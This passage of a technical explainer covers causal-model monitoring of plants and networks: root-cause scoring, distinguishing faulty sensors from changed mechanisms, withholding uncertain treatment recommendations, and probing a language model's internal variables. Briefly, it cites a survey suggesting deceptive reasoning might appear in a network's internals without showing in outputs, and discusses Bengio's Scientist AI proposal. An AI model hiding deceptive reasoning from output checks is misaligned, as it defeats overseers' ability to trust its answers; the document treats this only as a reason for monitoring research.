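where X₁ and both noise terms have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose X₁ is 0 and somebody forces X₂ to 5. X₂ is then 2.2 of its own standard deviations from its mean. If its noise is 0, X₃ is −5, or 2.9 standard deviations from its mean, so the effect looks stranger than its cause. (The paper prints variances of 3 and 2 for X₂ and X₃, but its equations give 5 and 3, which these figures use.) Given X₁, however, X₂ is 5 standard deviations out, more than anything else in the system.

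Ebtekar and colleagues also ran a toy experiment using an ordinary file-compression method in place of K(x). Each number in a chain of four was the previous one plus a random ten-digit number. At one step, they set all but one digit of the random number to zero. None of the four numbers looked unusual on its own, but the numbers before and after that step shared most of their digits. The compression method identified the altered step in all 100 runs.

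### A faulty sensor or a changed mechanism

In case B, the flow meter reads 120, but the valve accounts for only 100. More water may be flowing, or the meter may be wrong. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) distinguishes these possibilities by giving each variable a true value and a reading. A changed mechanism alters the true value, so its effects pass down the graph, while a faulty sensor alters only the reading and leaves downstream variables unchanged.

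The pressure gauge can therefore help to decide. If the flow really is 120, the pressure drop should be about 60, give or take 5. If the meter is wrong, the true flow is probably near 100 and the pressure drop should be about 50, give or take 5.6 (slightly more, because the true flow is now uncertain). If both kinds of fault are equally common and equally likely to produce a reading of 120, the odds are as follows:

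| Pressure drop | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | The flow has changed | 5.5 to 1 |
| 55 | Neither | About even |
| 50 | The meter is faulty | 6.6 to 1 |

A larger error is easier to classify. Suppose the meter reads 160 while the valve is at 50 and the pressure drop is 50. The flow is 12 standard deviations too high for the valve, and the pressure drop is 6 standard deviations too low for the flow. Conditional scores alone would indicate two broken relations. But that would require two mechanisms to change at once and nearly cancel out, whereas one faulty meter explains both deviations. Suhr and colleagues prefer the explanation with fewer faults, in line with the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis.

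The highest conditional score can also fall on the wrong variable. If the valve's position sensor reads 70 when the valve is at 50, the flow of 100 is 8 standard deviations too low for that reading. The flow then gets the highest score, although the fault is in the sensor that measures its parent, the valve position.

For the last variable in a chain, it may be impossible to tell which causal relation an input breaks. Nothing depends on the pressure drop, so a faulty gauge and a blocked filter look the same in the data. Suhr and colleagues show that even unlimited data cannot distinguish them if both faults produce the same range of readings. A second gauge at that point would help.

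Their program, CALI, needs a causal graph but no fault-free training data. It works as follows:

1. Fit each mechanism with a flexible curve through the medians, which a few bad readings hardly move, and estimate the distribution of the noise.
2. For each reading, compare three explanations: normal operation, a changed mechanism and a faulty sensor. For a faulty sensor, the true value is unknown, so the program averages over 100 simulated ones.
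3. Start by assuming that everything is normal, and add a fault only if it improves the fit by more than a penalty for rare events.

The penalty matters for borderline readings. Suppose the pressure drop agrees with the meter, and one reading in 1,000 comes from a changed flow mechanism that produces all flows between 0 and 200 equally often. At a flow of 120, ordinary noise is about five times as probable as a changed mechanism, but at 125 a changed mechanism is about 17 times as probable as noise.

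With three variables, CALI closely matched the results of an exhaustive search through all combinations of faults, and took 48 seconds instead of 1,191. In simulations with 15 variables, its F1 score for detecting and locating faults reached about 0.8 (1 is perfect) for shifts of at least four standard deviations.

Suhr and colleagues measured recall, the share of true root causes that a method ranks at the top of its list. On real light measurements from Causal Chambers, CALI's recall with the correct graph was 87 per cent for medium disturbances and 90 per cent for strong ones. A neural network without any graph did equally well on the strong ones, perhaps because no chain of causes in this apparatus is more than two steps long. CALI did worse with graphs that an algorithm had learned from the data. Those graphs contained fewer than a fifth of the true arrows.

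On the immune-cell protein data, where the disturbances were weaker, recall was 19 per cent with the accepted graph, compared with 28 per cent for the network without a graph. The cells have feedback loops, which a causal graph of this kind can't represent. When CALI found the right variable, it correctly distinguished faulty readings from changed mechanisms 86 per cent of the time.

Suhr and colleagues also ran CALI on 5,000 New York taxi trips. One record listed a 9.4-mile trip that took 12 seconds, cost $2.50, and ended almost where it began. CALI attributed this to a recording error, which fits, since the taxi would have had to travel at more than three times the speed of sound. CALI classified two fares of $52 as changes of mechanism, and both turned out to be the fixed fare for JFK airport, a real pricing rule for which the model had no variable. These are among six cases that the researchers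 chose for their high confidence, so they don't show how often CALI is right.

The method assumes that nothing in the system reacts to the readings themselves, which is false in many plants. If a controller adjusts the valve according to the flow meter, a faulty meter will change the actual flow, and the two kinds of fault become hard to tell apart.

### How much each relation contributed

A technician wants to know which relation broke. An operator faced with a high pressure drop may instead want to know what raised it, and the answers can differ. In the valve chain, substituting one rule into the next gives

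D = V + 0.5 × (noise in the flow) + (noise in the pressure drop)

Suppose the valve is at 60, the noise in the flow is 20 and the noise in the pressure drop is 5. The pressure drop is 75, which is 25 above its mean. The valve contributes 10 of this, the flow step 10 and the filter step 5. The valve contributes as much as the flow step, although the valve is only 1 standard deviation from its mean and the flow noise is 4 standard deviations from its mean.

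When mechanisms are nonlinear, the contribution of one noise term depends on the others. Janzing and colleagues handle this with Shapley values, a game theory method that adds the noise terms in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. The number of combinations doubles with each added variable and passes a million at twenty variables.

*Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster method called SIREN. For each variable, one neural network learns the rule that links it to its parents, and another learns the slope of the log density of its noise at each value. When an outlier arrives, SIREN recovers the noise terms and moves them in small random steps back towards ordinary values. At each step it follows the arrows in the causal graph to calculate how much the change in each noise term affects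 the density of the target variable, and it adds up these effects. The rules may be nonlinear, and the size of the noise may depend on the parents.

SIREN was tested with a ranking measure (NDCG) that equals 100 when the true root causes are at the top of the list. In the supply-chain column, only the top-ranked variable counts.

| Method | Random curved mechanisms | Delays in cloud services | Delays in a supply chain |
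|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 85.0 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| BIGEN, an earlier method by the same group | 75.7 | 89.4 | 56.8 |
| Shapley values (CausalRCA) | 58.6 | 92.2 | 77.0 |
| Size of the recovered noise (CIRCA) | 73.1 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| Each variable's distance from its own mean | 41.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |

SIREN did best where the mechanisms were curved or the noise varied in size. On the cloud delays, which followed linear rules, it only tied with Shapley values. The last two data sets are simulated, although the paper describes them as real-world. In the first two tests, recovering the noise at all helped more than replacing CIRCA with SIREN, so the simple conditional score may be a sensible starting point.

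*Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents BIGEN, which can also attribute an outlier to an arrow. It allows the strength of each arrow to vary, re-estimates the strengths from a batch of abnormal readings, and compares them with the old values. A batch can distinguish a steeper slope from extra noise, which a single reading like case B cannot do. A slope of 2.4 would give an average flow of 72 at an opening of 30 and 168 at an opening of 70, while a constant surplus of 20 would give 80 and 160.

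### When the assumptions fail

All these methods rely on the graph, and a missing arrow can go unnoticed until another relation breaks. The hidden bypass from earlier makes the true rule D = 0.5F + 0.5V plus noise. A model without the arrow from V to D will fit D ≈ 0.735F + 1.5, which works well because the valve and the flow normally move together. Then a surge raises the flow to 180 while the valve stays at 50. The pressure drop becomes 115, but the model predicts 134. The filter step scores 8.3, so a technician inspects a filter that is working normally.

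Suhr and colleagues measured how such errors affect CALI by altering the correct Causal Chambers graph. With medium disturbances, its recall of 87 per cent changed by the following number of percentage points:

| Arrows altered | Added | Deleted | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.3 | −1.4 | −3.3 |
| 12 | +0.6 | −9.3 | −10.2 |
| 20 | +0.6 | −15.3 | −13.9 |

A few errors in the causal graph did little harm, and unnecessary arrows did no harm. This suggests keeping an arrow when experts are unsure about it, provided there is enough data to fit the larger mechanism.

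A hidden common cause makes several mechanisms look broken at once. On 13 March 2019, all four river stations had very high conditional scores. Janzing and colleagues suggest the cause was heavy rain that morning, which their graph left out because modelling it would have required knowing the delays between rainfall and flow. A monitor would have reported four separate anomalies, but independent scores should rarely rise together, so a joint rise suggests a hidden common cause (see "Using alarms to find missing causes"). In simulations, Suhr and colleagues hid up to half of the variables from CALI, and its performance fell only modestly.

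The scores also depend on the shape of the noise distribution. If the flow noise still has a standard deviation of 5 but follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, deviations of 20 or more occur about five times a day at one reading a minute, instead of once in eleven days. The correct score for case B is then 5.7. The monitor can avoid assuming a shape by counting how many past noise values were at least as large. But with 10,000 past values the highest score it can support is about 9.2, so rare events remain hard to rank. Scores can also mislead when a cause lies far outside its past range, because the fitted curve may be badly wrong there and make the effect look broken. For CALI, capping extreme values before the calculation removed much of this problem.

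Several mechanisms may fail together. Conditional scores can still work in this case because each variable has its own score, but the theorem that limits propagation covers only a single root cause. It is harder to tell sensor faults from changed mechanisms. Suppose a surge really does raise the flow to 160 and tears the filter, so that the pressure drop stays at 50. These readings are the same ones that pointed to a faulty meter earlier, so a method that selects one fault over two will wrongly blame the meter. CALI performed well in simulations where faults came in linked pairs, but randomly chosen pairs would seldom resemble a faulty sensor this closely.

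### Working with part of the graph

A conditional score for a variable requires only that variable, its parents and the mechanism that links them. If engineers at a plant with fifty gauges understand only five of the causal relations between the gauge readings, they can therefore monitor those five without modeling the rest. However, they won't be able to trace an anomaly back beyond the variables in those five relations.

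If the arrows are known but the mechanisms are not, traversal methods look for an abnormal variable that has normal parents and a path of abnormal variables leading from it to the alarm. They would miss case B, because a flow of 120 is not abnormal on its own. In the SIREN tests, such a method scored 51.4 on the random graphs and 50.4 on the cloud delays, not much better than the ranking by distance from the mean.

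Suhr and colleagues also tested ScoreOrder, which ranks variables by their own outlier scores without using a graph. Like the cruder of the graph tests described earlier, it relies on the polytree assumption. That assumption fails in the example with X₁, X₂ and X₃, where X₁ affects X₃ both directly and through X₂, and the highest score falls on the effect. On the protein data, ScoreOrder still had a recall of 24 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for CALI with the accepted graph. Using the graph may not help when disturbances are weak and the graph is doubtful.

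## Recognising inputs the causal model does not cover

A conditional score is only as good as the mechanism behind it. In case C, the valve is at 98, ten units above any past reading, and the rule F = 2V predicts a flow of 196. A second rule might follow the same line up to an opening of 90 and then stay at 180. The two rules make identical predictions for every reading on record, so past data cannot favour either. At an opening of 98 their scores differ widely:

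| Flow at V = 98 | Score under the straight line | Score under the levelling curve |
|---|---|---|
| 196 | 0 | 6.6 |
| 180 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 150 | 44.8 | 20.0 |

A monitor that keeps both rules can forecast a flow between 180 and 196, give or take 5, and issue a fault warning only for a flow that fits neither rule, such as 150. But it must first use the parents' values alone to detect that 98 is unfamiliar.

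### Measuring support for the parents' values

If a mechanism is a table of probabilities, the monitor can count the past records in each row. Suppose a pump's chance of starting depends on the weather and the supply voltage. With a uniform prior, which treats all probabilities as equally likely beforehand, s starts in n attempts give

estimate m = (s + 1) / (n + 2), with standard deviation √( m(1 − m) / (n + 3) )

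| Conditions | Starts | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, normal voltage | 2,400 of 3,000 | 0.80 | 0.007 |
| Frost, normal voltage | 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Frost, low voltage | No attempts | 0.50 | 0.29 |

A failed start has a probability of about 0.2 in each of the first two rows, so both give it a conditional score of 1.6. Only the standard deviation shows that the probability for frost is based on three attempts. A monitor should store the standard deviation or the number of attempts with every probability, and attach a warning when a reading falls in a row with few attempts.

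The causal graph keeps the number of combinations to track manageable. Twenty gauges with three states each have about 3.5 billion joint combinations, and only a small fraction of them will ever occur in any one plant. But if no variable has more than two parents, each mechanism has at most nine rows, one for each combination of parent states.

For continuous parents, the monitor can count past readings nearby. With 10,000 readings of the valve, the expected number within one unit of a given opening is:

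| Valve opening | 50 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past readings within one unit | 800 | 35 | 9 | 2 | 0 |

If we require ten neighbours, the border of the tested region falls just below 80, well short of the highest recorded reading. The width of the window and the number of neighbours required depend on how sharply the rule could bend. An engineer who knows that the manufacturer built the valve to be linear up to 90 can reasonably accept fewer neighbours.

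When a variable has several parents, the check has to cover their combination as well as each one's range. Suppose the engineers have discovered the bypass and now treat both V and F as parents of the pressure drop D. A valve opening of 50 and a flow of 150 are each well within their past ranges. But past flows have stayed close to twice the opening, so the tested combinations form a narrow band, and this one is 10 standard deviations outside it. In this case the flow's own mechanism has also broken, which is why the combination is untested. Scores further down the graph are therefore less reliable after one alarm.

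### Effects that past treatment cannot reveal

A similar gap arises when the question is what an action would do. For a patient with recorded features x, the effect of a treatment is

effect(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)

where μ₁ is the average outcome with the treatment and μ₀ the average without it. To estimate both, we need similar patients of each kind. This condition is called overlap. Formally, the probability that a patient like x gets the treatment, known as the propensity score, must lie between η and 1 − η for some η above zero. If doctors never treat patients like x, the data contain nothing about μ₁(x), though a neural network will still output a number for it.

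*Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) frames this as an out-of-distribution problem. The part of the network that predicts outcomes under treatment has learned only from treated patients, so a kind of patient whom doctors never treat is out of distribution for it.

One method for detecting inputs that the causal model does not cover uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and leaves it on when the network makes predictions. Each run then acts as a slightly different network. The runs tend to agree on inputs similar to the training data and to disagree on others. If the variance of the estimated effect across runs exceeds a threshold, the system withholds its recommendation.

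The usual alternative is to withhold recommendations when the propensity score is close to 0 or 1. Jesson and colleagues built a test in which this goes wrong, with handwritten digits as the patients. In 10,000 images it has roughly these numbers:

| Digit | Treated | Untreated | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 556 | 4,444 | −1 |
| 2 | 556 | 0 | +1 |
| Each other odd digit | 278 | 278 | −1 |
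| Each other even digit | 278 | 278 | +1 |

Nobody can estimate the effect for twos, because the data contain no untreated twos. Nines have a low propensity score of 1/9, but they have the most data, including twice as many treated images as either threes or fours. Reasonable propensity cut-offs correctly reject twos but also start to reject nines, even though their estimate should be the best.

They also used two standard benchmarks with simulated outcomes, because the true effect has to be known. In one version of the infant health data, they removed all unmarried mothers, about half of the sample, from the training set but left them in the test set. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the effect estimates that were not withheld, for a design with a separate network for each treatment.

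| Test | Share withheld | At random | By propensity | By model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 50% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Infant health | 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Infant health, unmarried mothers missing | 50% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| ACIC 2016, a competition data set | 10% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Model uncertainty gave the lowest error with all six types of model tested. When unmarried mothers were missing from the training set, the propensity score did no better than chance, presumably because it describes who got the treatment and carries no information about which patients are missing.

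Disagreement between models reveals a gap only if the models can make different predictions there. For example, straight lines fitted to the valve's past readings all predict nearly the same flow at 98, and all would miss the levelling curve by about 16.

### Withholding recommendations in a hospital

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) later applied the idea to real patients, who were in hospital with acute heart failure and then developed kidney injury. Doctors must choose whether to reduce, keep or raise the dose of diuretics, drugs that drain fluid. Because there is no clear guideline, similar patients have received different treatments, which helps provide overlap. Overlap usually fails where doctors follow a strict rule.

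Of 530 hospital stays in the test set, 461 had propensity scores in the accepted range, from 0.21 to 0.9. The system then withheld another 139 recommendations as too uncertain, so roughly six in ten patients would get one. (The paper gives the number left after the first step as 461 in one place and 481 in another.)

The second step uses a different rule from the 2020 paper's. It computes an interval for the effect and withholds the recommendation if the interval includes zero. The interval also allows for a limited amount of hidden confounding, meaning unrecorded causes of both the treatment and the outcome. An effect of 10, give or take 6, passes this test although the estimate is imprecise, while an effect of 1, give or take 2, fails although the estimate is fairly precise. This rule is sensible for a doctor choosing a dose, but a monitor for coverage gaps should use the width of the interval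 instead, because a precise estimate near zero does not indicate a gap.

Gutman and colleagues estimate from old records that the two best models would raise the average recovery of kidney function from 22 per cent to between 41 and 46 per cent. Reducing everyone's dose did about as well, at 38 per cent, with no statistically significant difference from the models. The main results use only the overlap rule, so they provide little evidence on whether withholding the other 139 recommendations helped.

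*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) includes the option to abstain in the training objective. When a treatment rule abstains, it is scored as if it had chosen a treatment at random, plus a small bonus. If a coin flip between two treatments has an expected value of 50 and the bonus is 2, the rule should recommend a treatment only when its expected value is above 52. If abstaining means referring the patient to a doctor, the bonus has to reflect the value of that referral.

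### Variables never recorded together

Counting combinations of parents requires data that records the parents together. In *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023) study problems where such data is missing. They call a problem out-of-variable if no single data source contains all the variables that the new task involves. This can happen even if no distribution has changed.

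In an example from Guo and colleagues, a hospital laboratory records patients' lifestyles, blood tests and diseases. A research laboratory records blood tests and genomes but no diseases, and wants to predict disease from these data. The two data sets share only the blood tests. Guo and colleagues prove that this overlap is not enough to determine the prediction rule, because rules can differ by any amount and still agree equally well with the hospital's data.

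Suppose, in the same way, that the flow in our pipe also depends on the inlet pressure P, measured from its average and independent of the valve:

F = 2V + bP + noise

One plant records V and F, and another records V and P. At the first plant, the average flow is 2V for any value of b, so we cannot use a regression there to determine how much, if at all, pressure affects flow at the second plant.

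The unrecorded pressure, P, still contributes to the first plant's residuals, the differences between observed and predicted flow. If the remaining noise is symmetric around zero, the average cube of the residuals is b³ times the average cube of P. For example, if the average cube of P is 2 in the second plant's data and the average cube of the first plant's residuals is 54, then b³ is 27 and b is 3.

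This method needs a lot of data. If P has an exponential shape with a long upper tail and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5, then b can be estimated to within about 0.13 from 10,000 readings. With 100 readings, the error in the average cube is larger than the average cube itself. If P is symmetric, its average cube is zero and the method fails completely.

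Guo and colleagues tested a general version on synthetic data. For simple additive functions, its mean squared error was 0.32, against 0.31 for a predictor trained on all the relevant variables and 0.52 for one that ignored the new variable. With squares and interactions added, the errors were 0.71, 0.57 and 1.75 respectively. They do not claim to have a robust method for real problems.

A simpler observation in the same paper is more useful to a monitor. If we know the graph, we can assemble the whole model from separate data sets, as long as each variable appears with all its parents in at least one of them. For the chain V → F → D, data from one plant can supply the step from valve (V) to flow (F), and data from another can supply the step from flow to pressure drop (D). The combined model then predicts D from V, even though neither data set contains both.

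The drawback is that nobody can check for the bypass, because the test for a missing arrow from V to D needs all three variables in the same records. Engineers should therefore list every mechanism and every implied independence alongside the data set used to test it, and mark those that have not been tested.

### Keeping several graphs

Doubt may also concern the graph itself. As "Writing the causal model and testing it against data" explained, the three chains below fit the valve plant's past readings equally well. They agree on some questions and disagree on others:

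| Question | V → F → D | V ← F → D | V ← F ← D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve gauge reads 60. What is the average flow? | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| An operator sets the valve to 60. What is the average flow? | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| A technician forces the flow to 120. What is the average pressure drop? | 60 | 60 | 50 |

A monitor can compute the answer to each question from every graph that has survived testing, and warn only when the answers differ by more than the user can tolerate. An operator about to turn the valve needs to know that the correct graph is uncertain, but someone only reading the gauges does not. The warning should give the separate answers because an average can be misleading. With equal weights, the average answer to the second question is 107, which none of the graphs predicts.

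The AI safety paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a much more ambitious version of this idea, a "Scientist AI" that answers questions and pursues no goals. One component generates causal theories that could explain the data. Another answers each question by averaging over the theories, giving more weight to those that fit the data better and can be stated more briefly.

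Keeping many theories is meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and an action has a 30 per cent chance of causing harm under one and none under the other. Ordinary training may settle on either theory, so the system may estimate no risk. Averaging the two gives a 15 per cent risk, which would be enough to block the action under any cautious limit.

But averaging can also hide a disagreement between theories. In the proposal, every extra bit needed to state a theory halves its prior weight. If the levelling curve takes ten more bits to state than the straight line, it starts with about a thousandth of the line's weight. Past readings never change that ratio because both theories fit them equally well. The average prediction at V = 98 is then 195.98, which is so close to the line's prediction that it shows almost none of the disagreement.

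Bengio and colleagues also suggest rejecting an action even if only some sufficiently plausible readings of a safety rule make it dangerous, and a similar principle would work better here. But it is hard to decide how plausible a theory must be to count. If the threshold is too high, the monitor discards the levelling curve. Without a threshold, almost any flow at 98 will match some theory's prediction, and the monitor will warn about everything.

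Critics doubt the larger project. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as goal-directed AI and that the method has practical and theoretical shortcomings. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Bengio for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports further worries that the approach would be less sound in practice than on paper and that it may come too late to matter.

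The 2025 proposal acknowledges that researchers have so far generated causal theories in this way only for small, specialised problems. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later technical version, the arguments for accuracy and safety both rely on the system approximating the correct weighted average. These objections matter little for a plant with three candidate graphs, because a program can list all three and compare their answers.

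### Missing causes that raise no alarm

Keeping several graphs does not help if all of them omit the same cause. Sometimes that cause disturbs a measured relation, and the resulting alarms can help experts identify it ("Using alarms to find missing causes"). But it may leave every measured relation unchanged. For example, if a contaminant gets into the water, the valve, flow and pressure readings stay normal, so no check on those readings can detect it.

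A missing cause can also have been at work all along, so that it is built into the relations the model learned. Suppose a hospital records who gets a drug and who recovers, but not how ill the patients were:

| Patients | Share | Get the drug | Recover with it | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 50% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Mildly ill | 50% | 20% | 90% | 80% |

The drug raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points in both groups. But most patients who get it are severely ill, so in the records 58 per cent of treated patients recover, compared with 72 per cent of untreated patients. In a model with a single arrow from drug to recovery, the drug appears to lower the chance of recovery by 14 points.

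This model passes every check so far. With 10,000 patients in each group, both rates have a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. Overlap is perfect, since half of all patients get the drug. New patients keep recovering at the expected rates. The graph, like the one with only a valve and a flow meter, implies no independence to test. Gutman and colleagues stress that no test on the data can rule out hidden confounding, and that the resulting bias can persist however large the sample.

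The hospital can still ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. Here severity shifts the odds of getting the drug by a factor of 4 in either direction, from even odds to 4 to 1 or 1 to 4. An analysis that allowed for a factor of 4 would produce an interval containing both −14 and the true value of +10, so it would not lead to a recommendation. Gutman and colleagues allowed for a factor of only about 1.1. The hospital cannot estimate the right factor from the data, so it has to get it from people who know how doctors choose.

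Without such an allowance, the error first becomes visible when the hospital acts on the model. If the hospital stops giving the drug, the model predicts that 72 per cent of patients will recover, but only 60 per cent do. After 100 patients the shortfall is about 2.7 standard deviations. A trial that assigned the drug by coin flip would have revealed the error earlier, because about 70 per cent of patients given the drug would have recovered, compared with about 60 per cent of those not given it.

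## Checking a neural network's predictions against the causal model

So far, we have treated every value as an instrument reading. In many systems, though, a neural network estimates some of the values from images or text. We can use a causal model to test these estimates by comparing them with separately measured causes. If we know how the network solves its task, we can also use a causal model of that computation to test the network's internal steps.

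### Comparing a prediction with its causes

Suppose the plant has no flow meter, and a network estimates the flow from a camera image of the pipe's sight glass. A gauge measures the valve opening separately. The monitor feeds the measured opening into the mechanism for the flow, which gives a distribution of likely flows, and then computes how far the network's estimate lies from the centre of that distribution:

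gap = (estimate − flow expected from the valve) / √(noise variance + variance of the network's error)

With the valve at 50, the mechanism predicts a flow of 100, with a standard deviation of 5. The network predicts 120. If the network is exact, the gap is 4 standard deviations, as in case B. If the network's own error has a standard deviation of 10, the combined standard deviation is √(25 + 100) ≈ 11.2 and the gap is only 1.8 standard deviations. A gap larger than that occurs by chance about 7 per cent of the time. This network would have to predict about 145 for the gap to reach 4 standard deviations, so the check allows larger gaps for less accurate networks.

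Engineers can measure the network's error by running it beside a real flow meter for a while, on images not used in training. This figure needs to be accurate because if the error is really 10 but the monitor is set to zero error, about 18 per cent of ordinary readings will show a gap above 3.

The monitor could also use the mechanism to correct the estimate. Weighting the two values by the inverse of their variances gives a flow of 104, give or take 4.5, which is the best guess if nothing has broken. But if the flow really has risen to 120, the correction replaces a true value with a false one. Suhr and colleagues observe that measurement errors can often be corrected safely, while a changed mechanism needs careful attention. A network that misreads a picture acts like a faulty sensor, so the monitor should leave the estimate alone until the pressure gauge has helped to establish whether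 the network misread the picture or the mechanism changed.

### Errors that the check misses

The check relies on a valve reading that does not come from the network. Suppose instead that the network reads both values from the camera, as the heights of two indicator columns. Somebody moves the camera closer, and both columns look 20 per cent taller. The valve is at 50 and the flow is 100, but the network reads 60 and 120. Since 120 is twice 60, the gap is zero. Both values are also common, so no test on these two numbers alone can find the error.

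Shared errors can even make an inaccurate network fit the causal model as well as an exact one. Suppose the network's errors have a standard deviation of 5 for the valve and 10 for the flow. If the errors are independent, the difference between F and 2V has a standard deviation of √(25 + 100 + 4 × 25) = 15. If the flow error is always exactly twice the valve error, the two cancel and the standard deviation is 5, the same as for an exact network, so an engineer who checked only the fit to the causal model would not detect the errors.

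A separate valve gauge does not always prevent this. If the valve handle appears in the camera's pictures, the network may have learned to estimate the flow from the handle instead of the sight glass, because the flow was close to twice the opening in nearly all its training pictures. When the flow rises to 120 with the valve at 50, such a network still predicts 100 and passes the check. Engineers can test for this shortcut by covering the handle in some pictures and seeing whether the estimates get worse.

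The pressure gauge can reveal that the camera has moved, just as it could reveal a faulty flow meter. It reads about 50, which is 2 standard deviations too low for a flow of 120. One such reading is weak evidence, but the camera stays in its new position, so the average of four readings with independent noise would be 4 standard deviations too low.

Finding the source of an error is harder. Suppose the valve is at 40, the flow is 80 and the pressure drop is 40, but a camera that enlarges everything by half gives readings of 60 for the valve and 120 for the flow. Those two readings agree with each other, while the pressure drop looks 4 standard deviations too low. The model that Suhr and colleagues use treats faults in different variables as independent, so it would count the camera's error as two separate faults and rate a fault in the pressure gauge or the filter as more likely, even though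 both are working. A monitor should therefore record which values come from the same camera or network, and consider that they may all be wrong together.

### Turning pictures and text into variables

A causal model has variables such as valve opening and flow, but a camera produces pixels. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019), a survey, says it is very hard to specify from first principles what a vision component should output. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. A rule linking flow to valve opening is easy to write, but the monitor can apply it only after both values have been extracted from the image.

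In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) considers a network that uses a picture from a camera on an aircraft to estimate the aircraft's sideways offset from the runway's centre line and its yaw. The yaw is the angle between the aircraft and the runway. He assumes that a set of high-level variables drives the process that produces the picture. For example, turning the aircraft rotates the runway's sidelines in the picture by an amount that depends on the offset but not on the time of day.

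Valentin assumes that the offset and yaw are independent of everything else, such as lighting and the choice of runway. We can therefore test a network by changing only the time of day in a picture, which should leave the estimated yaw the same. The assumption can fail in the training data. If most of the pictures with a large yaw come from one windy airport, a network may learn to recognise the airport.

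An external check would compare the network's yaw estimate with the compass. If the runway's heading is 90 degrees and the aircraft's is 93, the yaw is 3 degrees, and an estimate of 12 should trigger a warning. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), another survey, calls for broader monitors of this kind, which consider the whole robot and how its parts interact as well as the vision component.

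The compass would also help detect pictures outside the system's limits. Valentin specifies offsets of up to 10 metres and yaws of up to 15 degrees to either side, and expects the network to reject pictures outside that range. Checking the network's estimates is not enough to enforce this, because a network trained only on yaws of up to 15 degrees may output 14 when the true yaw is 25.

The conversion discards anything in the picture that the causal model has no variable for. A truck parked on the runway changes neither the offset nor the yaw, so the check passes. The conversion may also produce a confident number from a picture that doesn't justify one, as happened with the network that labelled random static a truck. It is safer to pass on a range of values, or report that the value is unknown, and widen the causal check's tolerance to match.

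Text raises the same problem. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave a language model questions with definite answers and used search patterns to extract each answer from its reply. They excluded replies without a clear decision, less than 10 per cent of the total. Excluding them is reasonable in an experiment, but a monitor in use has to handle such replies, and they may be the ones that most need a warning.

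### Finding a known algorithm inside a language model

An external check covers only the network's outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, argues for monitoring the internal processing as well, because deceptive reasoning might show up there without affecting the output. Huang and colleagues had the more modest aim of predicting whether a language model's answer is right. Their causal model describes the network's own computation instead of a plant, and its variables are the steps of an algorithm that solves the task.

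In one task, PriceTag, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, "the price is above the lower bound" and "the price is below the upper bound", and answers yes if both are true. To find where the network stores the first variable, researchers swap pieces of its internal activity between two questions:

1. Ask whether 7 lies between 5 and 10. The network answers yes.
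2. Ask whether 6 lies between 8 and 12, and record the network's activations, the numbers it computes along the way. Here the lower-bound variable is false.
3. Ask the first question again, but replace one part of the activations with the same part from the second question.

If the replaced part holds the lower-bound variable, the algorithm predicts that the answer will change to "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of question pairs for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's prediction.

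A variable need not sit in a single neuron, so Huang and colleagues searched for directions in the space of activations with a method called Distributed Alignment Search. It makes the swap

new activations = (I − QᵀQ) × first activations + QᵀQ × second activations

where I is the identity matrix and the rows of Q are the directions that hold the variable. If the first activations are (3, 7), the second are (−2, 4), and the variable lies along the first axis, the result is (−2, 7). The search leaves the network unchanged and adjusts Q until the swaps have the predicted effects.

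### Predicting whether an answer is right

Once they have found the variable, Huang and colleagues use it in two ways. The first, **counterfactual simulation**, transplants the variable from a new question into questions that the model is known to have answered correctly. In the simplest form, the score is

score = (1/k) × number of the k transplants that give the answer the algorithm predicts

For example, one task gives the model a sentence that names two people and repeats one of the names, and the model must give the other name. The variable is whether the unrepeated name came first or second. In "Anna and Ben were at the shop, and Ben gave a ring to", it came first. If we transplant that value into a sentence that names Carl, then Dora, then Carl again, the answer should change from Dora to Carl. If nine of ten transplants have the predicted effect, the score is 0.9. If an unfamiliar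 style of question has corrupted the variable, the transplants will give mixed results and a low score.

The second method, **value probing**, trains a simple classifier to predict the variable's value from its location in the network. The score is the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely value, so a low score suggests that the network does not clearly represent any one value.

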